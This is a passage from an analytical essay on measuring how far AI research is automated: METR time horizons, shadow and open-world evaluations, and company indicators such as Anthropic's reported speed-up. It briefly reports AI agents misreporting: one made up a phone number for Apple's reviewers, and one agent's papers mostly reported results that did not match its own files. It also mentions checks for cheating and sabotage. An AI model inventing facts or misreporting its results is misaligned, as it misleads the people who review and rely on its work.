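Test-makers have since begun trying to measure the third rung. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several attempts. One benchmark, MLS-Bench, has agents devise and carry out improvements to machine-learning methods, and compares their results with those of human experts. In other experiments, agents have beaten experts at making a small language model train more efficiently. Someone who expects a fast take-off can fairly say that AI already has useful research ideas.

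In each of these cases, however, a person had chosen the number that the agent had to improve, so the agent could try many ideas and keep whichever raised it. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is like this. If most of it is, tests with a fixed target already measure the skill that separates the scenarios, but not if progress depends on deciding what to aim for.

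### How METR measures a time horizon

A score of 60 per cent on a benchmark does not tell anyone what an AI system could do at work. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed converting such scores into human time, and METR has published time horizons ever since. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a computer can check the result.
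2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. It runs the AI system six times on each task. Reviewers look through suspicious runs for cheating.
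4. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to show how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
5. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply the chance falls. Suppose *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1. The system then has a 50 per cent chance on a 12-hour task, 80 per cent on a 3-hour task and 20 per cent on a 48-hour task. Its 80 per cent time horizon is 3 hours, a more useful figure for someone who can't afford to have half the work fail.

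A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours. People often mistake it for how long the system works, but AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

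The human times come from people who start each task with no more context than a new hire. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time. The tasks are also much tidier than most jobs, and METR found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. Forecasters who hold the slow view therefore have good reason to doubt that a system with an eight-hour horizon can replace a day of an employee's work. These limits are a weaker reason to doubt the trend, because METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting points.

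### How much the tasks can still measure

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval spans about 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months, so no one could tell from this estimate whether the model was well ahead of the trend or behind it.

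The interval was so wide because METR was running out of difficult tasks. Few were long enough that the model failed them, and for many of the longest, METR had only guessed how long people would take. In May 2026 METR added an early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR then added some tasks that would take people far longer and some that are more open-ended in its November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. One company researcher's projection, which assumed steady four-month doublings, would have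 reached 40 hours only in the spring of 2027.

The new tasks can test more capable systems, but the times people would need to complete them are estimates, and timing enough people on month-long projects would be slow and expensive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

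The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested. This would make long tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower than it is.

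Changing the tasks has a larger effect. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and new testing software in January, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models were the same, but the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. Someone who switched from the old chart to the new one halfway through a monitoring project could mistake the change for an acceleration in AI progress.

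### Looking for a bend in the trend

If AI has begun to speed up its own development, capability trends should bend upwards. Forecasters who expect a slow take-off predict a steady or flattening trend. Testing either prediction requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has one. A bend can come from the way capability is measured rather than from a change in the rate of progress.

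Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take people rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2024, so some of the rapid growth that followed may have come from gains in this easier range.

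The easy stretch can't explain all the growth since. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 3.5 hours in August 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. Both horizons are well beyond the easy stretch, and they imply a doubling roughly every 3.4 months, though the wide interval for Opus 4.6 makes this rate uncertain.

The choice of curve also matters. METR found that an exponential fit its data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. The data end in March 2025, so they can't rule out a later departure from the exponential. METR also declines to fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown and because tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

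To test for a bend, an analyst should date the suspected change by when its cause occurred, such as the month a company's researchers got a much stronger model, because anyone who picks the date by looking at the chart will find a bend somewhere. The analyst then has to distinguish a jump from a change of slope. Suppose a company's models have been gaining 2 points a month on some index and have reached 60, when a much larger model scores 70. If the index keeps rising by 2 points a month, the best model should score 76 after three months and 82 after six. If the larger model has also sped up research, so that the index now rises by 3 points a month, the scores should be 79 and 88. With measurement errors of about 3 points, the analyst can't distinguish the two cases after three months but probably can after six.

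METR's assessment of Anthropic includes a graph of the company's public and internal models. METR rejected the idea that the graph shows only a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it with different groups of models and concluded that a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, matches the data quite well. The graph includes few models, and METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Lifland and colleagues note that METR would not be surprised by a true acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

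Even a well-established bend of this size would not settle the main disagreement. A one-off boost could produce it, but the fast view is right only if the line keeps steepening.

Support for the slow view comes from a chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which uses OpenAI's published figures on its internal work and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. At 80 per cent success, extrapolations based on METR's chart are 33 times the horizon that OpenAI found on its own work, and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both kinds of horizon double every four months, horizons on real work are only about 20 months behind those on benchmarks, and the fast view still holds, but with later dates.

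Naam's more damaging finding is that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. But four months is a short period, and the extrapolated horizons are converted from another index, which adds error. If the gap kept widening for another year, that would be strong evidence against the fast view.

### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI systems can do. They can overstate it because any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on. Harbor, a leading testing platform, is also a training platform. Passing a benchmark can also mean less than it seems to, since software maintainers would reject many of the AI-written fixes that pass SWE-Bench's tests.

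Benchmarks can also make AI look worse than it is. An agent that could do the rest of a task may fail because a website shows it a CAPTCHA. And while a company might spend $1,000 on an attempt at a job it cared about, a test-maker with hundreds of tasks can't spend that much on each attempt.

An open-world evaluation gives an agent one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in the real world. People may step in to clear an incidental obstacle, and evaluators read the agent's logs closely instead of averaging scores. These criteria are loose enough that an experiment can count as open-world even if it runs in a sealed environment. In one such experiment, Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic had Claude write a C compiler that can compile the Linux kernel, at a cost of about $20,000.

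Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX to run such evaluations regularly. Its 17 researchers have a range of expectations about AI. In their first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The researchers kept the programming easy because they were more interested in the rest of the job, which included publishing a privacy policy, completing Apple's forms and passing its review.

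The agent succeeded but made two errors. It forgot where it had stored the right login details, so a person had to help, and it made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The experiment cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had replied. The researchers warned Apple a month before publishing, since app stores may soon face thousands of such submissions.

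One success shows that an agent can do the job, which is useful as an early warning, but not how reliably it can do it. An agent that fails two times in three could still have produced the same result. The experiment is also weak evidence about take-off speed, because forecasters on both sides can expect AI to handle paperwork long before it directs research.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues applied the open-world approach to research. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent gets the central question of a good unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer. The agent can't find the solution online or remember it from training. The graders have spent months on the same question, so polished writing is unlikely to fool them.

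The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to a conference without telling the reviewers, but peer review is inconsistent. When two committees at the AI conference NeurIPS judged the same papers, they disagreed on roughly a quarter, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Developers can also choose not to report rejections. If they submit ten weak papers, each with a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one is accepted.

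For the experiment, two research teams supplied questions from unpublished papers they had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The "Personas" question was whether researchers can break down a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's internal weights. The "TabPFN" question was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for making predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate after the data changes.

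The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools and a computer. Each had $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for specialised chips, and free use of the web. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers. People intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for a more readable final draft.

The original authors rejected both papers, giving Personas 2 out of 6 and TabPFN 1. They liked the agents' literature reviews and thought the initial ideas resembled their own early approaches. The trouble came afterwards, and Kirgis and colleagues trace it to five failures:

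- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, then presented the failures as substantial findings.
- They answered criticism without imagination. The AI reviewers spotted many of the flaws that the experts later raised, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
- They did not start again when an approach failed. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it settled on arguing that the alarm was impossible.
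- They managed time and money badly. Both left more than half of their model credit unspent, and the Personas agent ended a planned 42 hours of exploration after 5.
- They lost track of instructions. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them unread.

The engineering went much better. The agents repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents also dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, and didn't fake results to make their papers more attractive.

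To see whether the fault lay with OpenClaw or Opus 4.8, the team repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent program, Codex. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a dataset with real changes in it, but it again ran experiments too small to support a conclusion and contributed nothing new. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving too little to test its best candidate properly or write it up.

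### What the fast view can object to

Two papers are a tiny sample, and someone who expects a fast take-off can fairly object to drawing conclusions about AI research from them. Kirgis and colleagues accept this. They found similar failures in all five of their runs, including two pilots, and offer the method as a complement to benchmarks. They can't say whether agents would do better on more routine research.

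The agents also had only six days, much less time than the original authors. But they left resources unused, and the graders objected to their choices and reasoning, not to a shortage of experiments. This is persuasive evidence that lack of time didn't hold these agents back. A comparison with a capable researcher given the same question and the same six days would be better evidence, but nobody ran one.

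The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own solutions. Several organisers are also publicly sceptical about runaway self-improvement. They disclose this, and they have released reviews and logs so that others can check their reading. The AI reviewers complained about the same flaws, which is somewhat reassuring. But the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a version, while the most lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, so we can't tell whether either would recognise a good paper.

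The most important objection from forecasters who expect a fast take-off is that agents that can do all the engineering unaided have already removed a large part of the work, and their judgement may improve as quickly as their engineering did. Kirgis and colleagues allow that automated AI research might not need the open-ended skills they tested. Their result therefore fits the early stage of a fast take-off as well as a slow one.

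Suppose an analyst thought in mid-2026 that an agent had a 35 per cent chance of producing an acceptable paper in the fast scenario and a 20 per cent chance in the slow one. A rejection has a likelihood ratio of 65 ÷ 80, or about 0.8, so it lowers a 50 per cent belief in the fast scenario to 45 per cent. The second rejection adds little because it has the same causes. For the end of 2027, the analyst might put the chances at 85 and 25 per cent. A rejection would lower a 50 per cent belief to 17 per cent, and an acceptance would raise it to 77 per cent. The shadow evaluation was a weak test when Kirgis and colleagues ran it, but it should become a strong one if they or others keep repeating it.

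### Evidence from newer models

Companies have released stronger models since the experiment, and Kirgis and colleagues planned follow-ups with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of papers. Other tests give some idea of what newer models can do. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, which is a third-rung task. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its own capability index.

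*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports a more favourable result. In each of five consecutive runs, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol chose its own question, did the research and wrote a paper, without research advice from people. AI reviewers judged the papers at or near the level of a workshop, which is easier to get into than a main conference.

Those reviewers read only the papers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* that this makes AI research look better than it is. They had three older agents write 117 papers. An AI reviewer that saw only the text gave the papers by one agent, Claude Code, an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above the 5.42 for typical human submissions to a leading conference. When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85. None of the 117 papers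 was good enough for a top venue. In 77 per cent of the papers by the weakest agent, Kimi Code, the reported results did not match the agent's own files.

Fujimura partly guarded against this by having a separate AI reviewer recalculate the results of each first draft before the agent revised it. It is still unknown whether experts would consider the questions worth asking. The instructions also narrowed the agent's choice of questions. During development, after Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, 14 of the agent's 15 candidate questions were about such problems. Anyone testing whether AI can choose research questions should publish the exact instructions.

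### Matching a test to a link in the scenario

| Link in the scenario | Suitable test | What a pass would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the engineering | Coding benchmarks, with maintainers reviewing a sample of the work | Whether research speeds up much, since both views expect a pass |
| AI completes longer projects | METR's time horizon, using one fixed set of tasks | Whether the skill carries over to messy work |
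| AI improves a method towards a fixed target | MLS-Bench or similar tests | Whether AI can choose the target |
| AI chooses good experiments | Repeated shadow evaluations | How often it succeeds, and whether progress then compounds |
| AI learns on the job | The same unfamiliar task many times, with notes allowed | Whether the learning carries over to other tasks |
| AI gets things done outside the laboratory | Open-world evaluations | How soon organisations will use it |

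An analyst with little money should follow the time horizon, which METR publishes for free, and spend the budget on testing how well AI systems choose experiments. FrontierMath's saturation suggests that another hard test with answers a computer can check would be a poor use of the money. The test of learning deserves more attention than it gets. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models of the time could keep notes on a complex board game but played no better after 30 attempts. Steady improvement on such a test would be evidence against slow scenarios that depend on AI being unable to learn from experience.

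Two changes would make shadow evaluations more convincing to both sides. Organisers could give human researchers the same question, budget and deadline, and mix their papers with the agents' so that the graders don't know which is which. AI companies could also supply questions from their own finished but unpublished projects, with an outside organisation supervising the grading. That would test agents on the research that matters most for take-off speed, without requiring the companies to publish their answers.

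## Measuring how far AI research is automated inside companies

A handful of companies hold much of the evidence that could help decide between the fast and slow views. Forecasters who expect a fast take-off think automated AI research will cause it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change, but they concede that recursive self-improvement would count against their whole thesis. Both sides therefore want to know how much of the research AI does, and how much faster AI improves as a result.

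Outsiders can't answer either question well. Researchers at the leading companies often work with a new model before its release, and the companies guard the details from competitors. Toner and colleagues warn that research might accelerate enormously with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company.

### Three figures that people confuse

Companies most like to publish the share of their code that AI writes. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. This share only measures who wrote the code, so Anthropic's staff are not necessarily five times as productive because they now write only a fifth of it. Measuring how much AI speeds up a task requires comparing the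 time it takes with and without AI, including the time people spend giving instructions and checking the result. For research as a whole, the comparison is between how quickly the company's models improve with and without AI.

Suppose a research team spends 40 per cent of its time on coding. AI now writes 90 per cent of the code, and coding goes three times as fast, even counting the time staff spend instructing the AI and checking its work. A project that took 1 unit of staff time now takes 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 3 = 0.73, so the team gets through about 1.36 times as many projects. If the team has no more chips for experiments than before, discoveries might grow only with the square root of its output, which would make research √1.36 = 1.17 times as fast. The team could truthfully report that AI writes 90 per cent of its code, that coding is three times as fast, or that research is 17 per cent faster.

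Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress much more significant than making employees 1.7 times as productive, and the same arithmetic in reverse shows why. Suppose half of past progress came from larger training runs, which AI does not speed up. The other half must then go 2.4 times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7. By the same square-root rule, AI must be multiplying the output of research staff by 2.4², or nearly six.

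The volume of code is also hard to interpret. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to infer from Anthropic's code output how much faster its researchers had become, though others at METR disagreed with the method. A reader gave a simple example in which half the work on every project is coding and the other half can't be sped up. However fast the coding becomes, the team can finish at most twice as many projects, so if its code output more than doubles, it must be writing more code per project. Some of the extra code will be useful, but the total doesn't show how much.

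### Trials with and without AI

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Several concern human oversight, such as how often AI systems produce defective work or try to sabotage experiments. These matter for safety but reveal less about take-off speed. The others range from tests of AI's research skills, which share the weaknesses of all benchmarks, to company accounts.

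A controlled comparison is more informative than a test of AI alone. Organisers give the same research tasks to people, AI systems and people working with AI. If AI alone does as well as people with AI, the people are no longer adding anything. The result depends on how skilled the participants are and what the rules let them do. Different people take part each time, so if the gap between AI alone and people with AI narrows from one trial to the next, the cause could be weaker participants in the later trial.

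In early 2025, METR ran the best-known trial comparing people with and without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of about five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

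The slowdown result is now out of date, since it reflects the tools of early 2025, and it came from programmers who knew their code unusually well. *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that in METR's later trial, programmers from the original group took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect, but the true saving was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part, or held back the tasks on which AI would help most, rather than risk having to do them by hand. Randomised trials become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people are willing to work without it.

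### What staff report and how they spend their time

Surveys are much cheaper. A company can ask its researchers how many hours a week AI saves them, or how far it could replace a newly hired junior colleague. But as METR's trial showed, people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. Chan and colleagues point out that novelty inflates people's estimates, but that once people get used to a tool, they expect more of it and may understate the gain. Surveys also miss tasks that AI has taken over so completely that researchers no longer think of them as part of their job.

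Poor design makes staff surveys even less reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the case Anthropic had made in its February risk report and concluded that a staff survey cited there provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. Asking the same people the same questions every quarter would help, because a constant bias would not distort the trend, although nobody knows whether the bias is constant.

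Records of how researchers spend their time don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. Chan and colleagues suggest using software that recognises what is on a researcher's screen and sorts the hours into activities such as coding, designing experiments, interpreting results and checking AI's work. The software can't record time someone spends thinking about a problem on a walk, and an hour spent checking AI's output may be more tiring than an hour of coding. The hours spent on each activity also change when a company changes its priorities. Researchers may object to the surveillance.

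Even so, this may be the best of the 14 measures for judging take-off speed. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week on coding and 15 on designing and interpreting experiments. If the researcher now spends 5 hours on coding and 30 on experiments, the time saved has gone into work that AI can't do, as forecasters who expect a slow take-off predict. If the researcher now spends 5 hours on each and 25 checking AI's proposals, AI has started to take over the choice of experiments. A survey of AI's productivity benefits could produce the same result in both cases.

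Companies could also record AI's part in their biggest decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or how to divide chips among teams. Whoever signs off a decision would note whether AI had drafted the memo, analysed the data, proposed the options or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. Making such decisions is close to the highest rung of CSET's ladder of research skills, a rung that had no benchmarks in January 2026. However, staff may play down AI's part to protect their reputations, and the measure would overstate useful automation at a company that lets AI make poor decisions.

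### Staff numbers, chips and spending

Researchers are easy to count, and outsiders can estimate their number from sites such as LinkedIn. But Chan and colleagues explain why the number may rise before it falls as AI takes over research work. While a few essential tasks still require people, each person who can do them becomes more valuable, so a company close to full automation might be hiring as fast as it can.

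An earlier sign is how a company divides its computing power between running AI agents for its own researchers and serving customers. If internal use doubles while customers' use stays the same, the company is relying more on AI for its own work, but if both double, it may just be growing. This comparison can mislead too, since customer demand may weaken, or a more efficient model may do the same internal work with fewer chips.

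Capital's share of spending is the cost of computing divided by all spending on research and development. Auditors can check it against accounts that companies already keep. It should rise as machines replace staff, but it also moves for many other reasons. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on the rest of its research and development, a capital share of 75 per cent. The next year it doubles its computing budget to pay for a larger training run, and the share rises to 86 per cent, although people are doing the same work as before. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading this figure together with the breakdown of computing, which would show whether the extra money went on training or on AI agents.

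### Delegated work, new tasks and unreleased models

Toner and colleagues also suggest some indicators that are harder to quantify. They rate the size and sophistication of the work researchers hand to AI as especially valuable to know. A company could record how often people step in, or estimate the fraction of its improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship. It could also compare how much computing power it gives to experiments designed by AI and by people, because managers who trust AI's research judgement will let it use expensive chips.

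Anthropic reports that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This measure is more relevant than the share of code, but its meaning depends heavily on how Anthropic counts the work. Suppose people do 100 tasks a month, as they always have, and agents do another 35 that nobody would have bothered with before. AI's share is then 35 ÷ 135, or 26 per cent, although it has not replaced anyone. The share would be the same if agents had instead taken over 26 of the original 100 tasks.

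A list of the tasks people still do also helps to tell these cases apart, because it can show that the total range of tasks is growing. One company employee at CSET's workshop had used AI to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than anyone could have built alone. Deciding which of them are worth using is then a further task, which may fall to people or be automated next.

The gap between a company's best internal model and its best released one affects nearly every public indicator. If progress becomes twice as fast, a model withheld for six months is ahead of the public one by what used to be a year's progress. The gap should widen if a company comes to value a model more for doing research than as a product. It can also widen because the model is dangerous or too expensive to offer to customers, so a company should report the reasons for a delay in release along with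 its dates.

The expectations in this table follow from each side's account of how research works, not from published forecasts.

| Measure | Fast view | Slow view |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone compared with people using AI | AI alone catches up, even at choosing experiments | AI alone catches up only on well-defined tasks |
| Researchers' hours | Hours spent designing experiments fall soon after coding hours | Hours move from coding into design and interpretation |
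| AI's part in major decisions | Grows from analysis to recommendations that people rarely change | Remains mostly drafting and analysis |
| Number of researchers | Steady or rising, then a late fall | Steady or rising |
| Computing for internal agents | Outgrows computing for customers | Grows roughly with the business |
| Capital's share of spending | Approaches 100 per cent | Levels off while people remain necessary |
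| Work delegated to AI | Soon includes whole research projects | Longer tasks, but people still direct them |
| Gap between internal and released models | Widens | Stays short, because companies need customers |

Most of these measures lag behind the automation they record. They can also change very little when the most important step in automation happens. If people do 5 per cent of the research and AI can't go ahead without them, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 20 times. Automating that last 5 per cent removes the limit, but it raises the share of research that is automated by only 5 percentage points.

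### The estimate for Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough attempt so far to measure the speed-up of research as a whole. METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

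The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's conclusion is narrower because it applies only to well-specified tasks.

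METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably had a larger role in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues derived their 1.7-fold speed-up from these figures. A simple calculation gives about the same number. The index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, an increase of 0.9 over the earlier rate. AI's 80 per cent share of that increase is roughly 0.7, which gives a speed-up of about 1.7.

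### How far the forecasts moved

Lifland and colleagues forecast when AI could replace the best human AI researchers. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. By 10 November, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Many things influenced them, but they named METR's report as the largest single source of evidence.

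They calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. This is compatible with their earlier finding that progress was running at 65 to 75 per cent of that scenario's pace, because the earlier figure covers a wide range of the scenario's numerical predictions, while the new one covers only how much AI accelerates AI progress. AI could be helping researchers more than in the scenario at this stage, even though many of the scenario's other predictions are behind schedule.

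Besides extrapolating research judgement and staff productivity, the team extended the trend in Anthropic's published levels of automation, which gave a date of late 2027. Another method used the growing help that researchers get from each extra point on the capability index. It gave December 2027 if staff reports of AI's help are accurate, and July 2027 if AI had given no meaningful help until a year ago. None of these methods assumes that further automation will speed up the trend, so someone who expects a fast take-off could call them conservative.

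The team's full model does allow for further automation, which is one reason for its earlier median of February 2027. When the team required its runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May as well as 1.7 times in November, the forecast moved later. So the forecast depends on how fast AI's contribution was growing before METR's measurement, and there is much less evidence about that.

### What a sceptic can say

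Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration may be a measurement artefact.

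The calculation also multiplies an uncertain number by a guess. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were a factor of 1.3. If AI accounted for 80 per cent of that increase, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.24. That is close to the value of 1.2 that the team tried for May, so very little of the surprise would remain.

Another objection is that the team kept only the model runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, which treats a speed-up that large as nearly certain. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given it less than a 4 per cent chance. If METR would report a doubling 60 per cent of the time when the speed-up really was that large, and 15 per cent of the time when it was smaller, the likelihood ratio is 4. Someone who trusted the model and started at 4 per cent would then move only to 14 per cent. The team could reasonably reply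 that the surprise showed the model to be wrong, so its 4 per cent deserves little weight. But then the model's forecast of February 2027 deserves less weight too. The simpler extrapolations are better support for a date in late 2027 or 2028.

People who take the fast view put more weight on the fact that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement). The lack of observed bottlenecks is evidence against slow scenarios in which the choice of experiments is already holding up progress, but weaker evidence against those in which the bottleneck is still to come. Toner and colleagues observe that when nobody has seen a bottleneck, it may not exist or it may not have started to slow progress.

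METR's estimate is good evidence that AI already contributes substantially to progress at one leading company. Forecasters who expect a slow take-off should change their minds if they thought AI would contribute almost nothing by now, though a one-off boost would still be consistent with a slow take-off.

### What companies disclose

Chan, Winter and colleagues collect some of what companies have said about their own work. OpenAI reports that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and Google reports that it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code. Statements like these would be true on either view, so their likelihood ratio is about 1. Anthropic's figures on supervision are more useful, but a reader would have to know how Anthropic defines and counts a task. Toner and colleagues call voluntary disclosure patchy because collecting the data takes effort that companies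 have little incentive to make, some of the data would help competitors, and companies may choose figures that attract investors.

Even an accurate disclosure can give readers the wrong impression. Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

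The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. Cotra notes that in early November Anthropic warned, in its filing to sell shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Companies should publish their estimate and its range, because a reader who learns only that a figure is below a threshold can't tell whether it is 1.2 or 1.97.

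### What laws and the White House accord require

Current laws require companies to report little of this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their most advanced models internally. It does not require them to report the share of research that AI does or the resulting speed-up. Chan, Winter and colleagues also examine New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They conclude that existing frameworks either don't cover internal research adequately or don't specify which indicators a company must report. The EU's AI Act may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

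Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could give governments a much better view of automated research, but only if those standards or the auditors' contracts require them to examine it.

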